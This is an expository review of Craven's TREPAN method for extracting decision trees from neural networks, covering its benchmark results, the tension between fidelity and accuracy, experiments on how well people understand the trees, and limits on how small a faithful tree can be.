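Craven measured everything by cross-validation. He split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. For the coding task, he used four parts instead of ten and kept similar genes in the same part, so that the test set could not contain a near-copy of a training sequence. He ran TREPAN with the thesis's settings (at least 10,000 cases per decision and at most 31 internal nodes), using a tenth of the training data to choose the most faithful tree from each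 series.

The baselines were C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, two programs that learn trees directly from the data. ID2-of-3+, Craven's improved version of ID2-of-3, uses m-of-n tests like TREPAN's and prunes its trees like C4.5. The table gives averages over the cross-validation runs. Size is the number of internal nodes, followed in brackets by the total number of conditions in their tests. The two numbers are the same for C4.5 because it puts one condition in each node.

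| | Coding | Heart | NETtalk | Promoters | Telephone | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, networks (%) | 94.1 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 65.3 | 92.2 |
| Accuracy, C4.5 (%) | 90.4 | 74.6 | 80.9 | 85.0 | 60.7 | 89.7 |
| Accuracy, ID2-of-3+ (%) | 91.9 | 76.2 | 85.3 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 90.8 |
| Accuracy, TREPAN (%) | 93.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 87.4 | 63.3 | 91.3 |
| Fidelity, TREPAN (%) | 94.1 | 96.0 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 96.8 |
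| Size, C4.5 | 153.3 | 15.5 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 35.0 | 11.2 |
| Size, ID2-of-3+ | 63.3 (344.3) | 13.0 (37.2) | 137.0 (258.0) | 13.2 (41.3) | 215.0 (475.5) | 7.1 (14.5) |
| Size, TREPAN | 9.0 (70.5) | 10.7 (24.4) | 26.2 (68.8) | 11.7 (105.5) | 9.5 (26.3) | 11.5 (29.7) |

(The thesis prints two of these figures in two versions. Its chapter summary gives 97.7% for fidelity on voting. One of its tables gives 109.9 conditions for ID2-of-3+ on the telephone task, which is impossible for a tree with 215 nodes, and another gives 475.5.)

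The networks were the most accurate on every task, but Craven had picked tasks on which networks did better than ordinary trees, so comparing TREPAN with the two baselines, C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, is more informative. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks and more accurate than ID2-of-3+'s on five. Its lead over both programs was statistically significant at the 0.05 level on coding, heart and telephone. TREPAN closed between 43% (promoters) and 87% (heart) of the gap in accuracy between C4.5 and the network.

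TREPAN was less accurate than ID2-of-3+ on NETtalk (83.9% versus 85.3%), and this difference was also significant. Craven attributes it mostly to the size limit. ID2-of-3+ used 137 nodes on this task, while TREPAN was limited to 31 and its fidelity was still rising when it reached that limit.

TREPAN's trees were smaller than those of other methods on some problems and larger on others. On coding, TREPAN needed 9 nodes and C4.5 needed 153. On promoters, TREPAN used more than 105 conditions and C4.5 used 7, but TREPAN's 2.4-point lead in accuracy was not significant. On voting, ID2-of-3+ came within half a point of TREPAN's accuracy with half as many conditions. From these counts, Craven concludes that the extracted trees are generally as comprehensible as the others.

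Any two accurate models agree much of the time, so high fidelity is partly to be expected. On voting, the networks were right in 92.2% of cases and C4.5's trees in 89.7%. They must have agreed on at least 92.2 + 89.7 − 100 = 81.9% of cases, even if they never made a mistake on the same case. TREPAN's 96.8% fidelity should therefore be compared with a baseline above 82%, not the 50% that coin tosses would give. The thesis has no fidelity figures for the trees that C4.5 and ID2-of-3+ grew from the data, so we can't tell how much of TREPAN's agreement with the networks came from imitating them and how much from learning the same task.

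The runs in Craven and Shavlik's earlier paper used smaller samples and trees and gave somewhat lower fidelity: 94.1% on heart, 85.7% on promoters, 92.4% on coding and 95.9% on voting. Fidelity was higher on all four in the thesis, with the largest gain, 3.4 points, on promoters, though accuracy there fell from 87.6% to 87.4%. The baselines also changed. C4.5's accuracy on heart rose from 71.0% in the paper to 74.6% in the thesis, which narrowed TREPAN's lead there from 10.8 points to 8.6.

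### Results on tasks that nobody picked for extraction

The accuracy results depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, used 27 public data sets without selecting them in this way. They trained several kinds of model on each, mostly neural networks and committees of networks. For each model, they used CART, an ordinary tree-learning program, to grow one tree from the model's outputs and another from the true answers. They counted a data set as suitable for extraction if the tree grown from the model's outputs was the more accurate in over half of 50 random divisions of the data. Between 16 and 21 of the 27 were unsuitable, depending on how they coded the inputs and which models they included.

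This does not refute Craven's results, since CART makes no queries and so lacks TREPAN's main advantage. Löfström and Johansson expected a dedicated extraction program to do better. But their result does mean that a tree fitted to a network's outputs is not generally more accurate. In their data, extraction tended to improve accuracy when there were many examples and many input features but few classes. TREPAN lost only on NETtalk, which had the fewest features and the most classes of the six tasks.

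Other researchers have tested TREPAN itself. *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* compares four extraction methods on three real credit-scoring data sets and reports that three of them, including TREPAN, produced very concise rules or trees with high predictive accuracy. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) reports a fidelity of 89.3% to 99.3% for TREPAN on seven data sets, close to the range in Craven's thesis. TREPAN still had the lowest fidelity of the methods compared in that paper, which introduced a competing method, HERETIC. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of translating a whole network into a single decision tree.

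### Two networks built by other people

Craven had trained the networks for the six tasks himself or with colleagues. For two more tests, he obtained networks from researchers who had built them without extraction in mind. As far as he knew, nobody had done this before.

The first network came from Andreas Weigend and colleagues, who had trained it to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark and wanted to understand what it had learned. The data ran from January 1985 to January 1994, with 69 input features for each day, and the last 216 days served as the test set. During training, Weigend's group had removed connections until the network used only 20 of the features. The network predicts the size of the next day's change in the rate. Craven used TREPAN to extract a tree that predicts only whether the network's output means "up" or "down".

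The tree has 5 internal nodes and 14 conditions, while C4.5 grew one with 103 nodes from the same data. The accuracy on the test days was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Network | 61.6 |
| TREPAN | 60.6 |
| ID2-of-3+ | 59.3 |
| C4.5 | 52.8 |
| Same direction as yesterday | 52.8 |

Craven gave the two baselines the same 20 features to check whether TREPAN had only benefited from the network's choice of features. C4.5 improved slightly, to 54.6%, and ID2-of-3+ fell to 57.4%.

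Over 216 days, the network made 133 correct forecasts and the tree made 131. In a later article on this network, *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, Craven and Shavlik say that the tree "equals the network in terms of predictive accuracy". That is a fair description, but a test this small can't easily distinguish the methods. None of the differences in accuracy was significant at the 0.05 level, not even the one between the tree and the rule of repeating yesterday's direction (p = 0.10).

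The tree's fidelity to the network was disappointing. It was close to 80% after the first node, and further nodes hardly raised it. The tree and the network therefore gave opposite forecasts on roughly 43 of the 216 days. Since they were almost equally accurate overall, each must have been right on about half of those days.

Craven then simulated trading on the forecasts, with a small charge for each change of position. The tree's profits followed the network's closely throughout, while the best directly learned tree ended about ten percentage points behind. His explanation is that most of the network's predictions lie near zero, where a tiny change in the inputs turns "up" into "down". A tree can't reproduce all these switches, but it can capture the regions where the network predicts a large move. This is plausible, but similar profits are weaker evidence of imitation than they seem, because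 two traders can earn the same amount from different decisions.

The elevator network gave better evidence for the same idea. Crites and Barto had trained it for 60,000 hours of simulated operation by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. It controlled four cars in a ten-storey building and outperformed the best hand-designed methods. At each decision, it estimated the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, and took the action with the higher value. TREPAN had to predict which action the network would take.

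Craven recorded 16,623 decisions from 30 simulated hours in which all passengers were travelling down, and used them as TREPAN's training data. The resulting tree has only 4 internal nodes and 14 conditions. In it, a car on its way up to any floor from the second to the ninth never stops, which makes sense when everyone waiting wants to go down. On new decisions under the same traffic, the tree chose the same action as the network 89.4% of the time. The figure was 90.8% with some upward traffic and 91.9% with twice as much, so fidelity did not fall under conditions absent from the training data.

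The network outputs a value for each action, so Craven could see how much each disagreement between the tree and the network mattered. He plotted the two values against each other for a random sample of decisions. The disagreements lay close to the line where the values are equal, and when one value was clearly higher, the tree nearly always gave the same action as the network. An error rate of about 10% therefore overstates how badly the tree misrepresents the network. Craven suggested adding a third class, "either", to the tree to show where the network's two values are close.

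### What each part of TREPAN contributed

To find out which parts of the algorithm mattered, Craven removed or changed them one at a time and measured fidelity on the six classification tasks as the trees grew to 31 nodes.

The m-of-n tests helped on most tasks. On promoters, a tree with a single m-of-n node was more faithful than much larger trees with one condition per node. Comparing trees by node count favours m-of-n tests, though, because a single node may hold a dozen conditions.

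Local feature distributions and best-first growth made almost no difference.

The artificial inputs mattered much more, but they did not always help. When TREPAN drew them uniformly instead of following the frequencies in the training data, fidelity fell considerably on heart, NETtalk and telephone. When it used only the training examples, relabelled by the network, fidelity fell on heart, NETtalk and promoters. On heart and promoters, fidelity often fell further as the tree grew, as one would expect when a program picks tests using only a few cases. Leaving out the artificial inputs made little difference on voting or on coding, where the training set was already large.

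On the telephone task the result was the reverse. Without artificial inputs, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%.

Craven's explanation is that many features in the telephone data depend on one another, so drawing them separately produces impossible cases, like the pregnant men among the artificial patients. As a simplified example, suppose that two yes/no measurements on a telephone line always agree, and that each is "yes" half the time. If TREPAN draws them independently, they will disagree in half of its artificial cases. The telephone data contain 2,686 examples, of which about 2,400 are available for training in each run. To reach its minimum of 10,000 cases at the root, TREPAN has to generate about 7,600, and about 3,800 of those would be impossible. The ensemble still classifies the impossible cases, but nothing in its training determined how. The tree then uses part of its limited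 size to describe these classifications, which doesn't improve its fidelity score because Craven measured fidelity on real cases.

The proportion of artificial inputs can't be the whole reason, since it was even higher on heart and promoters, where they helped. Their effect seems to depend on whether drawing the features separately produces believable cases. The three telephone results fit this account. Fidelity was worst with uniform sampling, which ignores even the frequencies of single features. It was better when TREPAN sampled according to those frequencies, and best when every case was real. Re-estimating the distributions lower in the tree should have reduced this problem, but evidently not by enough.

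As a remedy, Craven proposed instance models that include known dependencies, such as Bayesian networks, which state explicitly which features influence which. A user with enough real cases has a simpler check available: grow one tree with artificial inputs and one without, and compare their fidelity on held-out cases. (LIME, which also invents inputs to query, has sampling problems of a similar kind.)

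On promoters, fidelity levelled off as the trees grew. Craven suspected that the form of the tree was the cause, a problem that better inputs would not have solved. The promoter networks give noticeable weight to many of the 57 positions in the sequence, and a tree that takes all of those into account has to be big.

### Agreeing with the network and being right

Fidelity and accuracy are easy to confuse because both are percentages of test cases and both tend to be high. The promoter results show how they differ. Tree and network disagreed on 10.9% of the sequences. There are only two classes, so in each disagreement exactly one of them was right. The network was more accurate by 90.6 − 87.4 = 3.2 points. If the network was right and the tree wrong on a share a of all sequences, and the tree right and the network wrong on a share b, then

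a + b = 10.9 and a − b = 3.2,

which gives a = 7.05 and b = 3.85. The tree was therefore right in about 35% of the disagreements. The same calculation gives 34% for heart, 36% for voting and 42% for coding. (It doesn't work for NETtalk and telephone, where both can be wrong in different ways.)

We can also use these numbers to work out how often the trees reproduced the networks' mistakes. The promoter networks misclassified 9.4% of the sequences. The trees repeated the mistake on 5.55% of the sequences, or 59% of the networks' errors, and classified the other 3.85% correctly. When the networks were right, the trees agreed with them 92% of the time. The trees repeated 58% of the networks' errors on coding, 85% on voting and 91% on heart. Despite the promoter trees' overall fidelity of 89%, somebody who reads one to learn where the network goes wrong would miss about two fifths of its errors.

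An average can also hide differences between parts of the tree. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) therefore estimated fidelity separately for each leaf, as a probability interval. On 25 public data sets, they found the intervals well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities matched how often the tree and the network agreed. A reader can then see which leaves describe the network well.

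Whether a tree should correct the network's mistakes depends on what the tree is for. Zhou (2004) made this point in *Rule Extraction*, arguing against the standard criteria of the time, which Andrews, Diederich and Tickle had drawn up in 1995. Under these criteria, known as FACC, extracted rules should have fidelity, accuracy, consistency (similar rules from different training runs) and comprehensibility, all at once. Zhou argued that fidelity and accuracy conflict, because when the network gets an input wrong, the rules can't both match the network and be correct. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Zhou and colleagues had already run into it with one of their own extraction methods, which produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration and the opposite in another. They had no principle for choosing between the two.

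Zhou resolves this by separating two goals that researchers had mixed up. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims for an accurate model that people can read, such as one that shows a biologist what distinguishes promoters. The network is only a tool for getting that model, so fidelity is irrelevant and one should take the more accurate rules. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to explain the network itself, for example to a hospital that intends to go on using its diagnostic network. Accuracy is then irrelevant, and rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable, because they can't be an account of how it works.

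Craven reported both fidelity and accuracy without choosing which to prioritize, but TREPAN is designed for fidelity to the network. It discards the true classes at the start and selects the final tree by fidelity. A user who cares more about accuracy could easily change the last step to select the tree with the highest accuracy on held-out examples.

Zhou's argument matters most when the network is poor or the surrogate is already very faithful. Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on inputs that the network gets wrong, which make up 7.8% of cases on voting and 5.9% on coding. A tree with 96.8% fidelity can't differ from the network in accuracy by more than 3.2 points. In all four two-class tasks, most disagreements were mistakes by the tree, so copying the network more closely on those cases would have improved both measures.

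Later work has mainly agreed with Zhou. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, restated the argument for modern explanation research and argued that no position between the two goals is coherent. The readable model will either replace the opaque one or be a tool for studying it. In the second case, Bewley considers a surrogate that outperforms its target actively harmful, because it may hide the target's limitations. Recent work on extraction also separates the two tasks. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) assigns fidelity to one and accuracy on new cases to the other, and notes that each can also conflict with keeping the model simple.

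The "no halfway" position seems a little too strict for someone who has not yet decided whether to keep the network. A hospital might extract a tree, find it almost as accurate as the network, and switch to the tree. The hospital would need both the fidelity and accuracy figures to decide, but it would use them to answer two separate questions, so Zhou's warning against merging them into one score still holds.

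Newer experiments confirm that high fidelity doesn't guarantee a good predictor. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, fitted a linear model to its outputs, and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for, with 1 as a perfect score. The linear surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the real costs. The network itself scored 0.87 on the real costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data, which is simpler to obtain than the surrogate, scored 0.78. This is one data set, and the size of the gap probably depends on that particular network. If a network perfectly predicted the average cost for every kind of patient, the best linear fit to its outputs would be the same as the best linear fit to the data, so the surrogate's shortfall compared with the direct fit must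 come from errors in the network or in the fitting.

In a second test, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on middle-income districts. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest ones. But the surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle-income districts and slightly more accurately in the richest, so fidelity did not indicate which model to trust.

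Research on knowledge distillation has studied the same relationship on a larger scale. In distillation, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher", usually to produce a smaller or better network rather than an explanation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students that agree more with their teachers also gain more from distillation, although agreement never reaches 100%. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) reports that agreement was about the same across four pairs of image classifiers, while the gains in accuracy differed. These findings are compatible, because a student that makes many more mistakes than its teacher will usually correct some of them by agreeing with it more, as TREPAN's trees would have. Between models of similar quality, agreement is less closely related to accuracy.

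Systems that act, such as the elevator network, have no list of correct actions to measure accuracy against, only the reward they collect over time. Bewley shows that for these systems even fidelity has several meanings. Fidelity depends on the situations in which one compares the tree with the network, and each action changes the situations that follow. If the network is in control, the comparison covers the situations that the network brings about. If the tree is in control, its first departure from the network may lead to situations that the network would have avoided, and their behavior diverges further from there. Craven's 89% to 92% is fidelity of the first kind, since the network ran the elevators whenever he collected decisions. It measures how well the tree describes the network's decisions while the network runs the elevators, but not how long passengers would wait if the tree took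 over.

High fidelity on test cases does not guarantee good performance. Bewley cites earlier experiments in which decision trees learned to imitate programs that drive a car. The largest trees matched the programs on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but when the trees drove the car, medium-sized ones were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest.

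## Can people understand the extracted trees?

Craven measured the comprehensibility of TREPAN's trees by counting their nodes and conditions, and never asked anyone to read them. He called comprehensibility "a problematic issue" to measure and cited psychological studies to support the idea that people prefer simple concepts.

He also quotes Michalski's stricter 1983 standard, that the components of a learned description should be comprehensible as single "chunks" of information and should translate directly into natural language. Readers can judge whether a tree meets that standard by reading it, but not by counting its parts. An appendix to the thesis prints one tree for each of seven tasks.

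### Reading four of Craven's trees

The heart-disease tree has 7 internal nodes and 16 conditions. Its first test lists ten findings, such as a normal resting ECG and no angina during exercise, and a patient with at least four of them is "okay". The other six nodes have one condition each. For the remaining patients, they come down to two sentences:

- Diagnose disease if the exercise test shows a defect, or if fluoroscopy colours at least one major vessel.
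- Otherwise, diagnose disease only if the ECG shows hypertrophy, the ST segment does not slope upwards at peak exercise, exercise brings on angina, and the patient's chest-pain type is "asymptomatic".

A doctor could read this aloud to a colleague and apply it without a computer.

The elevator tree is even simpler. Only one of its five leaves means "stop" and the other four mean "continue", so the whole tree is one rule. A car never stops if it is going up to any floor from the second to the ninth, if it is at the highest floor with a waiting passenger, or if other cars are near the tenth floor. Otherwise, it stops if other cars are close to the second floor, if no other car is near the ninth, or if someone on either of those two floors pressed the button more than a certain time ago.

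The first of the tree's 4 nodes returns "continue" for cars on their way up to floors 2 through 7, and two later nodes do the same for floors 8 and 9. Moving those two conditions into the first node's list gives a 2-node tree that returns the same answer for every input. The number of nodes therefore depends partly on how TREPAN happened to express the rule. Craven suggested automating the search for such rewrites but left this for future work.

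The tree for protein-coding DNA has only 2 nodes, so it is the simplest of the seven by Craven's first count, but those nodes contain 41 conditions. Each condition checks whether a particular codon, a three-letter word of DNA, is present in the sequence or, in many cases, absent. The first node's test requires at least 11 of its 13 conditions to hold, and the second requires at least 14 of 28. The tree classifies a sequence as coding if it passes the first test and fails the second.

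Writing the second test as rules whose conditions are joined by "and" would take C(28, 14) = 40,116,600 rules. The test is easier to use than that number suggests, since anyone can go through the 28 conditions and check whether at least 14 hold. It is much harder to say what any one codon contributes, because a single condition changes the result only when exactly 13 of the other 27 hold. If each condition held half the time, independently of the rest, this would happen in C(27, 13) / 2^27, or 15%, of sequences. Someone who reads the whole list learns which way each codon counts, but can't sum it up in a short statement about coding DNA. The test therefore fails Michalski's standard, even though it is a single node.

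Trees can also be hard to understand because their features are unfamiliar, which neither of Craven's counts measures. The exchange-rate tree has one more node than the elevator tree and the same number of conditions. Its first test requires 5 of 10 conditions, one of which is that a certain function of Deutsche Mark futures exceeds −1.38. Two others compare the same quantity, a measure of the Swiss franc against franc futures, with 0.39 and with 0.16, so a value below 0.16 meets two of the five required conditions. A currency trader who knew how each indicator was calculated might learn something from this test, but most people could only work out whether its conditions were met.

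### Three things a reader might be able to do

"Understanding" a model can mean at least three different abilities, and a tree may support one without the others.

Simulating a tree means following its tests to find its output for a given case. Simulating the coding tree is tedious but not difficult.

To predict the target network's answers, a reader has to simulate the tree correctly and the tree has to be faithful to the network. Even a perfect reader of the coding trees would have predicted the networks' answers only 94.1% of the time, the trees' average fidelity.

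The tree alone can't show a reader where the network is wrong, because TREPAN discards the true class labels before it starts. To find an error, the reader has to know something about hearts or DNA that conflicts with the tree.

### Experiments with readers

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of presenting a classifier. Their experiment was one of the first to measure what readers could do with such models, rather than only asking for their opinions. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) describe the set-up in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* The participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. They classified cases, checked whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and judged whether two classifiers were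 equivalent, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. The results favoured decision tables, specifically single-hit tables, in which each case matches exactly one entry. Trees are therefore not necessarily the best format for beginners, although results from untrained students may not predict how well a cardiologist or an engineer would manage.

Piltaver and colleagues kept to trees and varied their shape. They asked 98 questions about trees that sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, a subject they chose because everyone knows it. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered all the questions, and the other 17 did only the first task. The trees were small, with at most 11 leaves, and had one attribute in each node. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

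| Task | What the reader had to do | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal described in a table | 97.6 |
| Explain | Say which attributes would have to change, or stay the same, to put the animal in a different class | 87.7 |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0 |
| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8 |

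Nearly everyone could simulate these trees by following a path, but data-mining experts did better than students on questions that required more than that. Experts got 96% of the "explain" questions right and students 83%. On the "discover" questions, experts got 89% right and students 64%. An experiment that only asks people to classify cases will therefore make trees look easier to understand than they are, and one that tests only students may underestimate how well experienced readers understand them.

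Question depth, which Piltaver and colleagues define as the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question, slowed readers down most. In the classification task, they compared questions of different depth while holding the number of leaves and the number of branches per node fixed. Greater depth significantly lengthened the answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons and raised the perceived difficulty in 16. The number of leaves also mattered, but only for nontrivial questions. This makes sense because somebody classifying one animal never looks at most of the tree. In Craven's heart-disease tree, classifying a patient with four of the ten findings takes one test, while classifying a patient who reaches the last leaf takes seven.

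### Trepan Reloaded

These experiments used trees as standalone classifiers. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) tested trees extracted from neural networks. Their version of TREPAN, Trepan Reloaded, aims to make the trees easier to read by preferring features that correspond to general concepts, on the theory that people are more familiar with these than with specialised ones.

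It takes the concepts from an ontology, a formal description of a subject that records, for example, that a loan applicant is a kind of person and a person is a kind of physical object. Each feature X gets an information content, which is low for general concepts and high for specific ones:

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts at or below X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology).

In Trepan Reloaded's small example ontology, 12 of the 13 concepts are at or below "entity", so its information content (IC) is about 0.03 (the paper prints 0.04). Two are at or below "loan applicant", which gives 0.73. Trepan Reloaded multiplies the ordinary information gain of a feature X by 1 − IC(X). A test on "entity" would keep 97% of its gain and a test on "loan applicant" only 27%, so the more specific concept has to separate the classes much better to be chosen. A feature that is not in the ontology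 gets a gain of zero, so the tree can never use it.

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on loan applications and another on the Cleveland heart-disease data. They extracted six trees from each network: a small, a medium and a large one with each of the two versions of TREPAN. The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Of these, 28 had a PhD and 47 knew something about decision trees, so they were not typical bank customers or patients. Each participant worked with either the loan trees or the heart-disease trees, without knowing which version of TREPAN had produced them.

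In the classification task, participants used a tree to classify a case. In the inspection task, they judged whether statements were true, for example that a woman's level of education could affect the decision on her loan. In the empowerment task, they said what a person could do to change an unfavourable decision.

| Task | Correct, TREPAN (%) | Correct, Trepan Reloaded (%) | Mean time, TREPAN (s) | Mean time, Trepan Reloaded (s) |
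|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87 | 94 | 43 | 24 |
| Inspection | 78 | 90 | 28 | 21 |
| Empowerment | 49 | 67 | 117 | 58 |

Readers did better with the new trees on every measure and rated them easier to understand. A few very slow answers with the TREPAN trees may account for much of the time saved on classification, since the standard deviation for those trees was 65 seconds, more than the mean. Even with the new trees, a third of the answers were wrong on the empowerment question, which is the one a rejected applicant would most want to ask.

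Fidelity fell only slightly as readability improved, by about 0.1 points on loans and 1 point on heart disease. Average fidelity over the two subjects was about 91.0% for TREPAN and 90.4% for Trepan Reloaded. The experiment did not test how well readers could predict the networks, but we can estimate this from fidelity and readers' accuracy if we assume that readers' mistakes are independent of the cases on which tree and network disagree. With two classes, a reader matches the network either when the reader uses the tree correctly and the tree agrees with the network, or when the reader misuses the tree and the tree disagrees with the network. This gives 0.87 × 0.910 + 0.13 × 0.090, or 80%, for TREPAN and 86% for Trepan Reloaded. By this estimate, the slightly less faithful tree would be the better guide to the network, because people make fewer mistakes when they use it.

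However, using an ontology to choose a tree's features can mislead readers about the network. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the example tree from Trepan Reloaded uses neither. It tests gender first, partly because the ontology treats gender as more general than being married or self-employed. A reader could easily conclude that the network relies most on gender and ignores credit history, but the tree is not evidence for either conclusion. Some of the improvement in readers' answers might also come from leaving features out rather than choosing more general ones. A comparison with an ordinary TREPAN tree restricted to the same features would show how much.

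Trees also did well in other experiments. Confalonieri and colleagues summarise one in which people with a background in machine learning answered questions about trees and rule lists extracted from opaque models. The participants were at least as accurate with the trees as with the rule lists, although the trees were much larger. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) reports that people found a tree more interpretable than a linear explanation of an image-recognition network, and that making the tree deeper improved neither understandability nor accuracy.

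In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues used rules from decision trees to train people to classify cases themselves. More rules convey more knowledge but may overload the learner, so they looked for the subset that taught best. Success here means classifying cases correctly, so the work is closer to Zhou's rule extraction *using* networks than to explaining a particular network.

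### Is size a good measure after all?

Freitas argued in a 2014 review that size should not be the only measure of comprehensibility, and this led Piltaver and colleagues to study question depth. Size doesn't reflect what the features mean, which is the difference between the elevator tree and the exchange-rate tree. Measuring size also gives every part of a tree equal weight, even though a person who wants one decision explained reads a single path. And a program that rewards small size may return a tree too simple to be accurate or informative, as Elomaa pointed out in 1994.

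People usually defend size as a measure because it is objective and easy to compute. A program can count nodes thousands of times while it builds a tree, but it can't test each version on human readers. Confalonieri and colleagues defend their own size measure on these grounds, and their data support it. Among their 63 participants, readers of more complex trees made more mistakes, took longer and found the trees harder to understand, and this held for both versions of TREPAN. Craven's assumption was therefore reasonable but incomplete, because the ontology made a difference to readers even after the researchers had allowed for size.

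The choice of what to count also matters. The measure that Confalonieri and colleagues used combines the number of leaves with the number of branches on the paths to them, but leaves out the number of conditions in each node. It would therefore give Craven's coding tree the same score as a tree of the same shape with one codon in each node. Counting conditions avoids this. Piltaver and colleagues propose a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves. If each leaf is weighted by the share of cases that end there, the sum is the average number of tests per case, which a program can calculate as easily as the number of nodes. For trees like TREPAN's, it would make sense to count the conditions along each path instead of the tests.

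### Finding the network's mistakes

Most of these tasks measured how well people can simulate a tree or answer questions about its structure. Neither Piltaver and colleagues nor Confalonieri and colleagues gave readers a network with known faults and counted how many they found, although finding faults is a large part of what a hospital would want an extracted tree for.

A biologist would recognise three of the 13 conditions in the first test of Craven's coding tree: the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA. These are the stop codons, which mark the end of a protein, so they almost never occur in the middle of a coding sequence. But the test gives them no more weight than the other ten conditions, and a sequence can fail two conditions and still pass. A sequence that contains two different stop codons can therefore pass, and the tree may then label it as coding.

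That is almost certainly a mistake, but the network may not have made it. An m-of-n test gives all its conditions equal weight, so TREPAN could have introduced the error while simplifying a network that treats stop codons as decisive. The heart-disease tree raises a similar doubt, because it counts raised fasting blood sugar as one of the ten findings towards "okay". The network may have learned this from a peculiarity in the data on 303 patients, or TREPAN's search may have added the condition by accident. Readers could find out which model made each mistake by running the network on sequences with two stop codons, and on the same patients with only their blood sugar changed.

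## When can a small tree be faithful, and how hard is it to find?

An extracted tree may have low fidelity because no tree of readable size imitates the network better, or because the search missed one that does. More computation helps only in the second case.

### How large a faithful tree has to be

Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" when x1 exceeds x2. The boundary between its two outputs is a diagonal of the unit square. A tree that tests one input at a time can split the square only along horizontal and vertical lines, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

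Cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width. It takes k − 1 tests on x1 to separate the strips, and one more test in each strip compares x2 with the height of the diagonal at the strip's middle. That makes 2k − 1 internal nodes. In each strip, the tree is wrong in two small triangles whose legs have length 1/(2k). Each triangle has an area of 1/(8k²), so all 2k of them cover 1/(4k) of the square. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the fidelity is

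1 − 1/(4k).

Five steps give 95% with 9 nodes, and 25 steps give 99% with 49 nodes. Reaching 99.9% takes 499.

No other tree of single-feature tests does better with the same number of nodes. Every leaf covers a rectangle. If the diagonal crosses it over a horizontal distance t, the rectangle contains a square of side t with half its area in each class, so the leaf misclassifies an area of at least t²/2. A tree with N internal nodes has N + 1 leaves, and their distances add up to 1. The total error is smallest when the distances are equal, which gives 1/(2(N + 1)). For N = 2k − 1, this is again 1/(4k).

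TREPAN can reduce the number of nodes with an m-of-n test. For example, a single node can test whether at least five of these nine conditions hold: x1 > 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and x2 < 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This test produces the same five-step staircase. The reader still has to work out that the nine conditions together roughly mean "x1 is greater than x2".

An exact tree can become much larger as features are added. A majority function outputs yes when more than half of its n yes/no features are on. One m-of-n test expresses it, but an exact tree of single-feature tests needs C(n + 1, (n + 1)/2) − 1 internal nodes when n is odd. That is 5 nodes for three features, 251 for nine and about 3 × 10^16 for 57. Small trees also approximate the function poorly. Suppose each of 57 features is on half the time. A complete tree with 31 nodes, TREPAN's limit in the thesis, tests five features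 on each path. If it outputs the majority of those five, it matches the function on only 60% of inputs.

Parity, which is true when an odd number of features are on, is harder still. Flipping any one feature flips the answer, so a leaf whose path skips even one feature is right exactly half the time. An exact tree needs 2^n − 1 nodes, or 1,023 for ten features, and a tree that never tests all ten on one path does no better than chance. A chain of m-of-n tests could count how many features are on, but TREPAN never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path.

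These functions are easy to compute, so a large tree doesn't mean the model is complicated. Another example, from Le and Weber (2026), *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, is deciding whether two points in a graph are at most two steps apart. If the points are people, Ann and Ben are at most two steps apart when they know each other or have an acquaintance in common. With 30 other people, 61 look-ups are enough to decide. But a tree can answer "no" only after finding, for each of the 30, a missing link to Ann or to Ben. There are 2^30 ways for each of the 30 to be missing exactly one of these two links, and each way needs its own leaf, so the tree has more than a billion leaves.

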